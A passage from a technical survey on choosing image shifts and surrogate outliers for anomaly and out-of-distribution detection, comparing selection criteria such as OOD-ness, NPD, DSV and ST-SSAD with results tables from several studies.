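| House numbers | 79.2 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
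| Textures | 75.3 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 76.1 | 74.6 | 77.9 |
| Mixed objects (TinyImageNet) | 78.5 | 77.6 | 80.7 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 73.7 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Rotation and translation improved detection of house numbers and textures but worsened it on the other four sets. A ranking based on CIFAR-10 alone would have made them look useless. The selected shifts beat the ordinary classifier on all six sets, though sometimes by less than a point. Adding the class-recognition tasks raised the mean from 80.8% to 84.4% but lowered the result on textures to 78.0%.

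### How much the search adds

Mohseni and colleagues measured the contribution of each step with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

| Shifts used | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All seven, equal weights | 90.36 |
| All seven, learned weights | 91.72 |
| Selected set, equal weights | 92.90 |
| Selected set, learned weights | 93.12 |
| Set and weights chosen with the help of outliers | 93.24 |

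Choosing the set of shifts accounted for 2.5 of the 2.8 points gained. Learning the weights afterwards added only 0.2, so an engineer with limited time could probably skip that step.

In the last row, the search used real outside photographs instead of the classification loss, looking for shifts that made the network's predictions on those photographs as uncertain as possible. The improvement was 0.12 points, about the size of the variation that Mohseni and colleagues report between repeated runs on CIFAR-10. For this pair of datasets, in-distribution data were nearly as good a guide as outside photographs. But the photographs came from a general collection of small images, not from the CIFAR-100 test set, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowing the actual outliers could help.

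The comparison also lacks a row for rotation alone. Using all seven shifts is a weak baseline, because few engineers would do so by default. The result therefore shows that combining shifts carelessly can do harm, but not how much the search improves on the usual choice.

### Costs and the need for labels

Each trial in the search takes 50 epochs, so trying all 128 sets would take 6,400 epochs. Training the final network for labelled data takes another 800. Each batch also includes every setting of every selected shift, so with three shifts of four settings each, a batch of 64 photographs grows to about 768 images. Mohseni and colleagues list training time and memory as limitations.

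Scoring is also slower than with an ordinary classifier. In the paper's timing test, the full method took 76.3 seconds and the ordinary classifier took 9.3, while CSI with its averaged score took 163.2. Using only the main output layer avoids the extra work at test time but reduces the mean AUROC from 95.7% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 79.3% on CIFAR-100.

More basically, the search needs class labels. With a single class, a classifier can reach zero loss by always giving the same answer, so L_main can't be used to tell good shifts from bad ones. Mohseni and colleagues do report results without labels, including 90.9% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for CSI. Those networks leave out the main classification task, but the description of the search gives no replacement for L_main. The results therefore show that the selected shifts can work on unlabeled data, but not how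 to select them without labels.

Classification performance may not always identify the best shift. When Tack and colleagues added rotation to SimCLR on unlabelled CIFAR-10, outlier detection improved but the accuracy of a simple classifier fell slightly, so choosing shifts by that accuracy would have ruled out rotation. With labels, rotation raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.8% to 94.8% and also improved detection on six of the seven sets of outliers. The criterion may therefore be more reliable in the labelled setting for which Mohseni and colleagues designed it.

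### Choosing the strength of a shift

OOD-ness can also help set the strength of noise, blur and Cutout. An engineer can train one contrastive model, apply noise at several standard deviations, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and calculate OOD-ness for each. At zero strength, the copies are identical to the originals, so OOD-ness is exactly 50%. It will usually rise as the noise gets stronger.

Choosing the highest value would then mean choosing the heaviest noise, which leaves only static. A more sensible use of the sweep is to find a range of strengths, from the weakest noise with an OOD-ness clearly above 50% to the strongest noise through which people can still see the content. Tack and colleagues report only one value for noise on each dataset, so no published curve shows where in this range the best strength lies.

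Mohseni and colleagues trained the network to tell several strengths apart instead of choosing one. Their noise levels were 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a typical pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, noise at 0.8 has about ten times the variance of the image itself. They chose extreme settings deliberately. They report that ordinary training with these transformations as augmentations did not converge, but the transformations were still useful when each had its own output layer.

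The blur levels were also 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, but the same number doesn't mean the same strength for every shift. If these are widths in pixels, the 0.3 level is almost invisible. Next to an edge where brightness jumps by 100 out of 255, it changes a pixel by about 0.4, which is lost when values are rounded to whole numbers. The network would then have to give different labels to nearly identical images, as with the mirrored 8s. Calculating OOD-ness for each level separately would reveal such a problem before training.

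No measure based only on normal images can find the best strength for every application, because the best strength also depends on the type of anomaly. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes a method that uses unlabelled data containing anomalies to learn different settings for different types of anomaly, even when the normal data are the same. OOD-ness would give the same answer in all of those cases.

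### Combining shifts

There are two common ways to combine shifts. Tack and colleagues multiply them, so four rotations, each with and without noise, give eight versions of every image, and the network treats all eight as different. A batch of 512 images then holds only 64 different photographs, instead of 128 with rotations alone. Mohseni and colleagues give each shift its own task, so three shifts with four settings each need 12 versions of an image, whereas multiplying them would need 4³ = 64.

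Adding a second shift to rotation slightly improved CSI's results on one-class CIFAR-10, but the gains didn't follow the shifts' individual ranking. The AUROC was 94.60% with permutation, 94.65% with noise and 94.66% with blur. Permutation was clearly the second-best shift on its own and had the second-highest OOD-ness, but it added no more to rotation than noise or blur did. Permutation and rotation both change an image's layout, so the network may learn similar things from both, whereas noise and blur affect fine detail. The differences between the three combinations are too small to confirm this explanation.

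Ranking shifts individually is therefore a poor way to choose a combination. Picking the two with the highest OOD-ness would have given rotation and permutation, the pair most similar in what they change. A search over whole sets, like that of Mohseni and colleagues, can account for this overlap.

AutoAugOOD, the automatic method from *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, also combines several transformations into one negative. It weights each transformation by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Like OOD-ness, this divergence can be large for changes unrelated to content, so a high weight doesn't guarantee that a transformation makes useful outliers.

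### Criteria that need no class labels

Two newer criteria could in principle replace the classification loss when there are no labels. Dai and Fan (2025), in *AUTOUAD*, proposed the normalised pseudo discrepancy (NPD) for tuning anomaly detectors. It compares a detector's scores on held-out normal data with its scores on artificial points. The artificial points come from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the training data in each feature, but with no correlation between features. The measure is

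NPD = (m_gen − m_val)² / (2 · (v_gen + v_val) + ε),

where m_gen and v_gen are the mean and variance of the scores on the artificial points, m_val and v_val are those on the held-out data, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the means are 5 and 2 and both variances are 1, NPD is 9/4, or 2.25. If both sets of scores also follow bell curves, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 98%.

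NPD is thus closely related to OOD-ness, but OOD-ness compares sets of artificial outliers using a fixed detector, while NPD compares detectors using a fixed set of artificial outliers. To choose a shift with NPD, an engineer would train one detector per shift and keep the shift whose detector has the highest NPD. Because the formula squares the difference, a detector that rates the artificial points as more normal than real data can also get a high NPD, so the engineer should check the sign of the difference too.

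Dai and Fan tested NPD on 38 tabular datasets, with 500 search steps per run. The table shows the mean AUROC (%) for four detectors with random settings, default settings, the settings chosen by NPD, and the best settings found with the test labels.

| Detector | Random | Default | NPD | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 74.7 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| Autoencoder | 81.9 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
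| Deep SVDD | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| DPAD | 71.2 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 83.4 |

NPD came close to the best possible result for the support vector machine but was no better than random choice for Deep SVDD. In a further test of five detectors on 14 small datasets, it beat three other label-free criteria for two detectors and came last for another two.

One of those five detectors, NeuTraL AD, learns its own transformations, and the search included how many it should learn. NPD reached 70.6% with this detector, against a best possible 76.2%. This is the closest Dai and Fan came to testing the choice of a shift, and they used tables rather than images. On images, artificial points with independent pixels would look like static. Nearly every detector would separate them from photographs, so NPD might be of little help in choosing the best shift.

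In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization* (2026), Garg and Wang proposed a criterion closer to that of Mohseni and colleagues. They cluster unlabelled images and train a classifier using the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. They argue that a network detects outliers well if it has learned a consistent way of dividing up normal data that also works on new normal images, whether or not the divisions match real classes.

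The first test used handwritten digits as the normal data and clothing images as the outliers. With random labels, accuracy on new digits was 10.7% and the AUROC was 84.3%. With pseudo-labels from clustering, the figures were 94.2% and 93.2%, and with true labels they were 99.5% and 97.4%. Accuracy and AUROC rose together, though the test compared only three sets of labels.

Garg and Wang then used the same idea to choose a method for learning the representation. On CIFAR-100, the four methods they compared had nearest-neighbour accuracies between 57% and 62%, and the most accurate method also had the highest AUROC, at 86.2%. The order was similar on CIFAR-10. But nearest-neighbour accuracy normally requires true class labels, so these results are weaker evidence about selection without labels.

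Accuracy on pseudo-labels is misleading when the number of clusters varies, because fewer clusters make an easier task. On CIFAR-100, ten clusters gave the highest test accuracy (88.7%) but the lowest AUROC (74.5%), while 200 clusters gave an accuracy of 79.0% and an AUROC of 86.2%. Garg and Wang therefore look at the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the number of clusters with the smallest gap also had the best AUROC. On CIFAR-100, the gap was smallest with 100 clusters, whose AUROC was 85.7%, half a point below the best. They acknowledge that the gap alone isn't enough to find the best number.

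To rank shifts, one could keep the clusters fixed, train a classifier with each candidate shift and compare the accuracies on held-out images. This would be the search of Mohseni and colleagues with pseudo-labels in place of class labels. Garg and Wang didn't test it, and the clusters could bias the choice. For example, if the clustering separates aeroplanes by the colour of the sky, the criterion would favour shifts that help the network recognise sky colour, even if the outliers are birds against the same sky.

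## Matching the shift to the outliers expected in use

OOD-ness and the other criteria based on normal images measure how a shift changes the data, but not whether the changed images resemble the outliers the detector will encounter. Training with surrogate outliers assumes that they do, and outlier alignment is the degree to which this assumption holds. Yoo and colleagues ran a large test of how much alignment matters.

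### Three detectors and 420 tasks

Yoo and colleagues trained three kinds of detector with 13 transformations. The first was a transformation classifier like Golan and El-Yaniv's, and the second was Deep SAD with transformed images in place of known anomalies. The third was a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a transformed image and learns to restore the original. It scores a new image by how much its output differs from that image.

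To see whether a transformation helped, they compared Deep SAD with Deep SVDD, and the denoising autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. The transformation classifier has no such counterpart, because without transformations it has nothing to predict.

In 60 of the 420 tasks, Yoo and colleagues made the outliers by altering normal images. They painted a black patch over the images (Cutout), flipped them upside down or inverted their colours, and used each alteration on each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and of a house-number dataset. In the other 360 tasks, one class was normal and another supplied the outliers. Four datasets with ten classes each give 4 × 90 such pairs.

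In one example, the outliers were flipped versions of normal photographs. A detector trained with flipped images had an AUROC of 98%, compared with 67% for one trained with Cutout. The next table gives AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10 for four of the transformations. GEOM combines rotation, flipping and translation.

| Detector | Shift in training | Cutout outliers | Flipped outliers | Inverted outliers | Other classes |
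|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | Cutout | 97.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| | Flip | 77.1 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| | Inversion | 74.6 | 66.3 | 97.0 | 69.0 |
| | GEOM | 81.3 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 62.1 |
| Deep SAD | Cutout | 99.9 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| | Flip | 72.7 | 87.6 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| | Inversion | 67.4 | 65.9 | 97.3 | 69.5 |
| | GEOM | 93.8 | 75.8 | 69.9 | 68.2 |
| Transformation classifier | Cutout | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
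| | Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| | Inversion | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| | GEOM | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

All three detectors did best when trained with the shift that had produced the outliers. This result was almost certain, because detecting flipped images after training on them, for example, is an ordinary supervised task.

Yoo and colleagues compared each detector with its counterpart using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired results lean consistently in one direction. With Cutout outliers, the denoising autoencoder did better than an ordinary autoencoder when it trained on Cutout, CutPaste or thin pasted strips, all of which change only part of the image. Training on blur made no significant difference, and training on any of the other nine transformations, including rotation and noise, made it significantly worse.

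Even the right kind of transformation can fail at the wrong strength. The test outliers were made with Cutout, using patches that averaged 19% of the image's width. Training with Cutout patches up to 40% of the image's width improved the denoising autoencoder, patches of 50% made no significant difference, and patches of 60% or more made it worse.

When the outliers were real classes, rotation and flipping were the most helpful transformations for both Deep SAD and the denoising autoencoder. The ranking of the transformations hardly changed when Yoo and colleagues repeated the autoencoder comparison with 16 different training settings. But they had no measure of how closely, for example, a rotated dog resembles a cat, so alignment is only an explanation that fits the results of these 360 tasks.

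Results on two real classes, the digits 6 and 9, support this explanation. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. With 6s as the normal data and 9s as the outliers, an ordinary autoencoder reached only 54.9%, because it reproduced both digits well. A denoising autoencoder trained with rotations reached 90.3%. It had learned to turn rotated 6s upright, so it also turned the 9s into 6s, and its output differed greatly from its input.

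### Why rotated aeroplanes hide cars and trucks

Aligning the shift well with some outliers can make others harder to detect. Rotated aeroplanes improved Deep SAD's detection on average but worsened it for cars and trucks, which Deep SVDD had detected easily.

Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the backgrounds. Photographs of cars and trucks usually include the ground, which already sets them apart from aeroplanes. A rotated aeroplane usually has sky around it, so training against rotated aeroplanes biases the detector towards outliers with sky, such as birds. The denoising autoencoder showed a similar but smaller bias. An airport that mainly needs to detect vehicles on a runway could therefore do worse with the shift that performs better on average.

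### Cherry-picked shifts and openly declared knowledge

If alignment matters this much, a researcher can make almost any method look good by choosing the shift after seeing which one works. Yoo and colleagues argue that researchers have done this, and that such cherry-picking exaggerates the field's progress. One study they cite used the same kind of surrogate outlier on all its datasets except three medical ones, for which it used images from another medical dataset. Studies of outlier exposure took their outside photographs from a superset of CIFAR-10 when testing on CIFAR-10 and from a superset of ImageNet when testing on ImageNet.

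These examples show that researchers fitted their choices to the dataset, but not that they looked at the test labels first. There is more direct evidence of label use for graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, reviewed ten methods that train without labels and found that their published settings often depended on labels. One method, for example, used a weight of 0.8 on two citation networks and 0.6 on a third, all chosen using the true anomaly labels. When Li and colleagues varied the settings, the worst AUROC averaged 7.3% to 30.0% below the best, depending on the method. Reporting only the best setting therefore overstates the performance a user without labels could expect.

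Yoo and colleagues do accept that surrogate outliers are a way to build in domain expertise about known types of anomaly. For example, a leather factory that has dealt with scratches for twenty years has good reason to train on artificial scratches. The choice is fair if the engineers make it before they measure performance on labelled outliers and say which defects they had in mind. Their results then support a claim about scratches, and a separate test on stains or holes would show how far the detector generalises.

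### A scratch on a textured surface

Suppose this factory photographs its leather at 256 × 256 pixels, and a typical scratch is 80 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. The scratch covers 160 of the image's 65,536 pixels, or about 0.24%.

An engineer with only normal images would reject rotation, because leather looks much the same at any angle. Gaussian noise changes every pixel, so it passes the invariance check and would probably have high OOD-ness. On this evidence, noise is the obvious choice, as it was for the DTD textures.

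A scratched leather panel has normal grain over more than 99% of its surface. Training against noise teaches the detector to notice a change of grain across the whole image, so a single thin line may barely affect the score. Noisy images are clearly outside the normal data, but they don't resemble a scratch or any other likely defect in leather. In Yoo and colleagues' controlled tasks, where the outliers also had local damage, training with noise was worse than using no surrogate outliers. Those tasks used photographs and digits, so the effect on leather could differ.

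A thin strip in another colour, pasted at a random place and angle, imitates a scratch much better than noise does. It might have a lower OOD-ness than noise because it leaves most of the image unchanged, so a ranking by OOD-ness could put it last. In the CutPaste study, such strips did far better than rotation on leather. The engineer can still use the normal images to discard shifts that don't change the data, but has to choose among the rest by considering which defects to expect in use.

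### How close the resemblance has to be

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents surrogate outliers as a way to label regions without normal data as anomalous, rather than as imitations of real outliers. On this view, they should be spread widely, and only some need to lie near the real anomalies. The paper also reports that its model generally did worse on unknown anomalies than on synthetic ones, so spreading surrogate outliers widely doesn't remove the problem of matching them to real ones.

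Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, directly measured how well synthetic defects align with real ones. They represented images with a fixed network and calculated the average change from normal images to synthetic defects and from normal images to real defects. The angle between the two changes is 0° if they point the same way and 90° if they are unrelated. They then trained a simple classifier to separate normal images from synthetic defects and tested it on real ones. The carriers in the table are reusable transport containers.

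| Normal data | Angle, synthetic to real | Angle between two halves of the real defects | AUROC, synthetic defects only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD textures | 42° | 15° | 99.5 |
| MVTec AD objects | 65° | 37° | 87 |
| Carriers | 73° | 23° | 70 |

Groups with a larger angle have a lower AUROC, but there are only three groups. The angle between two halves of the real defects shows how much the measurement varies by itself. Once that angle is subtracted, textures and objects have almost the same gap (27° and 28°), although their results differ by more than 12 points. Alignment is therefore unlikely to be the only reason synthetic defects worked so well on textures.

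The training method matters too. With the same common kind of noise pattern as the synthetic defect, the simple classifier reached 65% on the carriers, while three specialised anomaly detectors reached 87–90%. Wahyudi and colleagues got similar results with ten noise patterns in the detectors they tested, and conclude that synthetic defects for such detectors apparently only need to differ from normal images. None of their synthetic defects came close to the real ones, so they could not test whether realism would help further.

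*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives an example of poor alignment within MVTec AD. Generated defects in metal nuts formed a tight, separate cluster, while most of the real defects lay among the normal images, and the AUROC was 66%. Adding one real example of each defect type raised it to 84%. Generated and real hazelnut defects overlapped from the start. Alignment seems to matter most when a detector learns the boundary of normal data from surrogate outliers alone.

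### Estimating alignment without labels

An engineer without labelled outliers may still have a batch of unlabelled images from actual use, some of which are outliers. *DSV* (Yoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses such a batch to choose the strength of a shift. The name stands for discordance and separability validation, after two quantities that together describe alignment.

Let n be the representation of a normal training image, s that of a shifted image and o that of a real outlier, and let d be the distance between two representations. Then

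discordance = (d(n, o) + d(s, o)) / d(n, s) − 1,

separability = (distance from n to o, measured along the direction from n to s) / d(n, s).

Discordance is 0 if the outlier lies on the line between the normal image and the shifted image, and grows as the outlier moves away from it. Separability is 0 if the outlier is level with the normal image and 1 if it is level with the shifted image. The outlier and the shifted image coincide when discordance is 0 and separability is 1.

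Neither quantity can be calculated without knowing which test images are outliers, so DSV replaces them with surrogate losses. Let N, S and T be the sets of representations of the normal training images, their shifted copies and the unlabelled test images, and let d now be the average distance over all pairs from two sets. The losses are

L_dis = d(N ∪ S, T) / d(N, S),

L_sep = (standard deviation of T along the direction from N to S) / d(N, S),

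L_DSV = L_dis − min(L_sep, ½) / L_dis.

The engineer trains one detector for each candidate strength and keeps the one with the lowest L_DSV. (The published formula has max in place of min, but Yoo and colleagues explain that a higher L_sep is better only until it reaches ½, which requires min.)

In a small example, the normal training image is at (0, 0) and its shifted copy is at (4, 0). The test set has one normal image, also at (0, 0), and one outlier. The table shows three possible positions for the outlier.

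| Outlier | Discordance | Separability | L_dis | L_sep | L_DSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

For the outlier at (4, 3), the distances to the normal and shifted images are 5 and 3, so the discordance is 8/4 − 1 = 1. The perfect match at (4, 0) has the lowest total loss. L_dis alone does not distinguish it from the outlier at (1, 0), which the shifted image overshoots by a wide margin.

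### Choosing a patch size on 21 inspection tasks

Yoo and colleagues tested DSV on the 15 categories of MVTec AD and six kinds of painted metal part. They used four shifts that alter a patch of the image and tried 17 patch sizes for each, from 0.001% to 64% of the image's area. CutAvg fills the patch with its own average colour, and CutDiff darkens it with a soft edge. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent.

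| Shift | Mean over all sizes | New random size each time | Best other selection rule | DSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 73.9 | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| CutAvg | 73.9 | 81.7 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| CutDiff | 74.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| CutPaste | 78.8 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 88.4 |

With CutPaste, DSV reached 88.4%, compared with an expected 78.8% for picking one patch size at random and keeping it. Drawing a new random size each time is a stronger baseline that also needs no test data. It reached 84.1% with CutPaste and beat DSV with CutAvg. Across all the results, DSV was still significantly better than each alternative. The tests only compared sizes of the same shift, so they don't show whether DSV could choose between different shifts, such as noise and CutPaste.

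On carpet images, changing only the size of the Cutout patch moved the AUROC from 24.2% to 81.5%. Yoo and colleagues looked at three of the sizes in detail. The pixel counts in the table are based on an assumed image size of 256 × 256 pixels.

| Share of the image's area | Approximate pixels | AUROC (%) | L_DSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 3 | 34.4 | 0.536 |
| 0.128% | 84 | 81.5 | 0.027 |
| 4% | 2,600 | 43.7 | 0.559 |

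A patch of three pixels hardly changes the carpet, and the network did not separate normal from defective test images. With the medium patch, the real defects lay between the normal and the shifted images. The largest patch changed the normal images most clearly, but it produced surrogate outliers far from everything else, including the defects, and training with it gave a result below chance.

The loss for the largest patch also supports reading the formula with min. If all the test images lie close to the training images compared with the shifted ones, L_dis is about ½ and L_sep is about 0. Using min then gives a total of about ½, near the reported 0.559, whereas max would give about −½.

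### Learning the settings by gradient descent

DSV needs a fully trained detector for every candidate. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2025), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, avoid this with ST-SSAD, which adjusts the shift while the detector is training. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the detector to separate normal images from images shifted with the current settings.
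2. Compare the representations of the normal, shifted and unlabelled images, and change the settings slightly to improve the alignment.

The second step minimises the validation loss

L_val = ½ · average over T of (‖t − μ_N‖ + ‖t − μ_S‖),

where t is the representation of an unlabelled image, and μ_N and μ_S are the mean representations of the normal and shifted images. Before calculating it, ST-SSAD centres all the representations and rescales them to a fixed overall spread. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every image to the same point. In the small example above, the loss is 1 for the outlier at (4, 0) and 1.22 for the one at (1, 0).

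Gradient descent requires a shift whose output varies smoothly with its settings. Cutout's doesn't, because each pixel is either inside the patch or outside it. ST-SSAD therefore uses CutDiff, which darkens a soft-edged spot of adjustable size, proportions and angle. For differences between classes, it uses rotation by any angle. The gradient also includes the effect that new settings would have on the detector's next training step.

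Because the search can get stuck, Yoo and colleagues start it from four different settings. They keep the run whose anomaly scores vary most across the unlabelled images, reasoning that a wide spread usually means better separation.

They first tested ST-SSAD on carpet images with 25 kinds of artificial defect, made using CutDiff with different sizes and proportions. ST-SSAD approximately recovered the settings and reached an AUROC of 100% every time. They then tested it on 41 tasks with real outliers, of which 18 used house-number digits, with 2s or 6s as the normal data and one other digit as the outliers. ST-SSAD had the best result in 16 of them. With 6s as normal and 9s as outliers, it learned to rotate by 180° and reached 94.4%, compared with 81.7% for random rotations.

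The other 23 tasks each covered one defect type from MVTec AD. The next table shows the AUROC (%) averaged over the defect types in each category. "Random" means the settings changed at every training epoch.

| Category | Autoencoder | Random CutPaste | Random CutDiff | ST-SSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable (8 types) | 64.1 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| Carpet (5) | 37.0 | 35.4 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| Grid (5) | 75.9 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 87.5 |
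| Tile (5) | 64.8 | 64.6 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| All 23 types | 60.9 | 60.2 | 68.4 | 72.2 |

ST-SSAD had the best overall mean and the best result on 9 of the 23 defect types. But its lead over random CutDiff came entirely from the grid category. Random CutDiff had the higher mean in the other three, and the overall difference between the two was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

ST-SSAD did much worse than random CutDiff on bright oil stains on tile (55.4% against 83.7%) and long threads on carpet. Yoo and colleagues attribute these failures to CutDiff's inability to imitate either defect, but random CutDiff has the same limits, so this can't be the whole explanation. When no setting matches the defect, training with a variety of patches may be safer than settling on one.

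### What the unlabelled data must contain

Both methods assume that the unlabelled images include outliers, and that these are like the ones the detector will meet later. They also need enough of them. If a fraction γ of the test images are outliers and the normal images form a tight group, the analysis behind DSV gives approximately

L_dis ≈ ½ + (γ/2) · discordance,

L_sep ≈ √(γ(1 − γ)) · separability.

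With equal numbers of normal images and outliers, L_dis rises from 0.50 to 0.75 as the discordance goes from 0 to 1. If only 1% of the images are outliers, L_dis rises from 0.500 to 0.505, a change that ordinary variation between batches could easily hide. Production lines usually have far fewer defects than benchmark test sets, so an engineer might have to collect images for weeks or deliberately include suspicious ones.

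Normal images must also look the same in training and in use. If the factory has changed its lamps since the training images were taken, every new image differs from the training data, and the methods may tune the shift to imitate the new lighting. The detector would then learn to flag the change in lighting, which is a harmless covariate shift.

ST-SSAD could also work poorly on a mixture of defect types, because it compares the unlabelled images with the mean of the shifted ones, and a single mean can't be close to both scratches and large stains. Yoo and colleagues tested each defect type separately, so their results don't show how well it would work on a mixture. Each of DSV's MVTec AD tasks covered a whole category rather than a single defect type.

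Slight contamination of the training set seems less serious. ST-SSAD's mean AUROC on cable defects was 70.3% with no anomalies in the training images, 72.9% when anomalies made up 1% of them, and 69.5% at 2%.

If no outliers are available, real examples from neighbouring classes may be better stand-ins than synthetic ones. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) reports that one can rank sound detectors effectively without real anomalies, but that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of stand-ins. Recordings from other classes or with other attributes generally worked better than synthetic changes. The Gaussian samples from Dai and Fan's AutoUAD did no better than a simple measure of variance.

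### New kinds of scan and new diseases

One kind of surrogate outlier may not be enough in medical imaging. A skin lesion classifier might receive a chest X-ray, which is a new modality and looks completely different from the training images. It might also receive a photograph of a skin disease absent from its training data, which is a new class but may differ from the training images only in small details.

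*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) compares surrogate outliers made in pixel space with ones made in latent space. Pixel-space outliers are heavily distorted images, such as a training image with extreme colour and shape changes, cut into 16 shuffled tiles. Latent-space outliers are representations that never exist as images. They are made by fitting a bell curve to the representations of each class and sampling points from its outer edge.

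They also varied the inliers, which are altered examples that the detector should still accept. Pixel-space inliers are mildly altered images. Latent-space inliers come from the outer edge of each class's bell curve, the same region that other methods use for latent-space outliers. The next table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over ten medical datasets.

| Surrogate outliers | Artificial inliers | New modality | New class |
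|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Latent space | None | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| Latent space | Pixel space | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| Pixel space | None | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| Pixel space | Pixel space | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Pixel space | Latent space | 98.5 | 86.5 |

Without artificial inliers, pixel-space outliers outperform latent-space ones by 22 points on new modalities but by only 2 points on new classes. This difference would be expected if synthetic outliers work best when they resemble the outliers met in use. A shuffled, distorted skin image is about as unlike normal skin as an X-ray is, but it has little in common with a slightly different lesion.

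Adding latent-space inliers to pixel-space outliers raised the result on new classes from 59.9% to 86.5%. Narayanaswamy and colleagues explain that these inliers are difficult examples, which training moves closer to the centre of their class. The improvement on new diseases therefore came from a better description of normal data rather than from surrogate outliers that looked more like diseases. Latent-space outliers did worse on both kinds of test than a method with no surrogate outliers, though that method also differs in other ways.

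### Time series and graphs

The same approach works for data other than images if one can describe the likely anomalies. *End-To-End Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Deforce, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extends self-tuning to measurements over time. The surrogate outliers imitate six types of anomaly, such as a spike, a gradual trend or a flat stretch. Gradient descent adjusts the anomaly's severity and, in some tasks, its length, while its position stays random. The method tries each type and keeps the one whose surrogate outliers best match the unlabelled data.

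The method had the best overall results on six tasks. In four of them, the researchers inserted the anomalies into heart recordings with the same procedure that produced the surrogate outliers, which favours their method. The other two are a harder test, with walking as the normal movement and jumping or running as the anomaly.

For graphs, Li, Wang and van Leeuwen chose settings by looking only at the detector's scores. If the detector flags k items as anomalous, their measure is

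T = (m_flagged − m_rest) / √(v_flagged + v_rest),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the anomaly scores in each group. A high value means that the flagged items stand well apart from the rest. Unlike DSV, the measure doesn't compare surrogate outliers with the data, so a detector that confidently flags the wrong items can also get a high value. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen recommend it only for comparing settings of the same detector.

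## Deciding image by image whether a shift changes the content

A shift tuned to the expected outliers still applies to the whole dataset, so it can be wrong for some images. An aeroplane on a runway has an obvious right way up, but one seen from below against the sky doesn't. A detector that uses rotation as its shift treats the turned copies of both as outliers. If 15.3% of the aeroplanes are rotation-agnostic, a batch of 128 photographs contains about 20 of them, and their 60 or so turned copies get the wrong label. Dropping rotation would avoid these errors but also give up the useful surrogate outliers from the other 108 photographs, so the alternative is to decide separately for each image.

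### Stopping a rotation predictor before it memorises

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proposed adaptive positive or negative data augmentation (PNDA). PNDA uses an image's rotated copies as positives if the image is rotation-agnostic and as negatives otherwise.

To sort the images, PNDA trains a network to predict which of four rotations produced a picture. It then measures the network's uncertainty by the entropy −Σ p·log p of the four predicted probabilities. The entropy is 0 if one angle has all the probability and log 4, or about 1.39, if all four have equal probability. The aeroplane on the runway should therefore have a low entropy and the one in the sky a high entropy.

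This works only if training stops early enough. A network trained too long memorises the orientation of every training photograph, including those with no visible orientation, and the entropy becomes low for all of them. To find the stopping point, Miyai and colleagues trained on 80% of the images and tracked the rotation accuracy on the other 20%. They then trained on all the images for the same number of epochs, which was 10 on both their datasets.

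A second step widens the gap between the two groups. The network keeps learning rotations only from images whose rotation it predicts fairly confidently, while another loss pushes entropies away from the midpoint, (log 4)/2 ≈ 0.69. An image counts as rotation-agnostic if its entropy, averaged over its four rotations, is above 0.89 after this step.

This threshold causes a problem for images that look normal at two of the four angles, such as vertical stripes. An ideal predictor would give each of the two angles a probability of one half, so the entropy would be log 2, exactly the midpoint. PNDA would then use all the rotated copies as negatives, although the copy turned by 180° is normal.

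The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a simple classifier at recognising ordinary classes from the learned features. All results use a small network. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and MoCo v2 is a contrastive method similar to SimCLR.

| Data and method | No rotation | All positives | All negatives | PNDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
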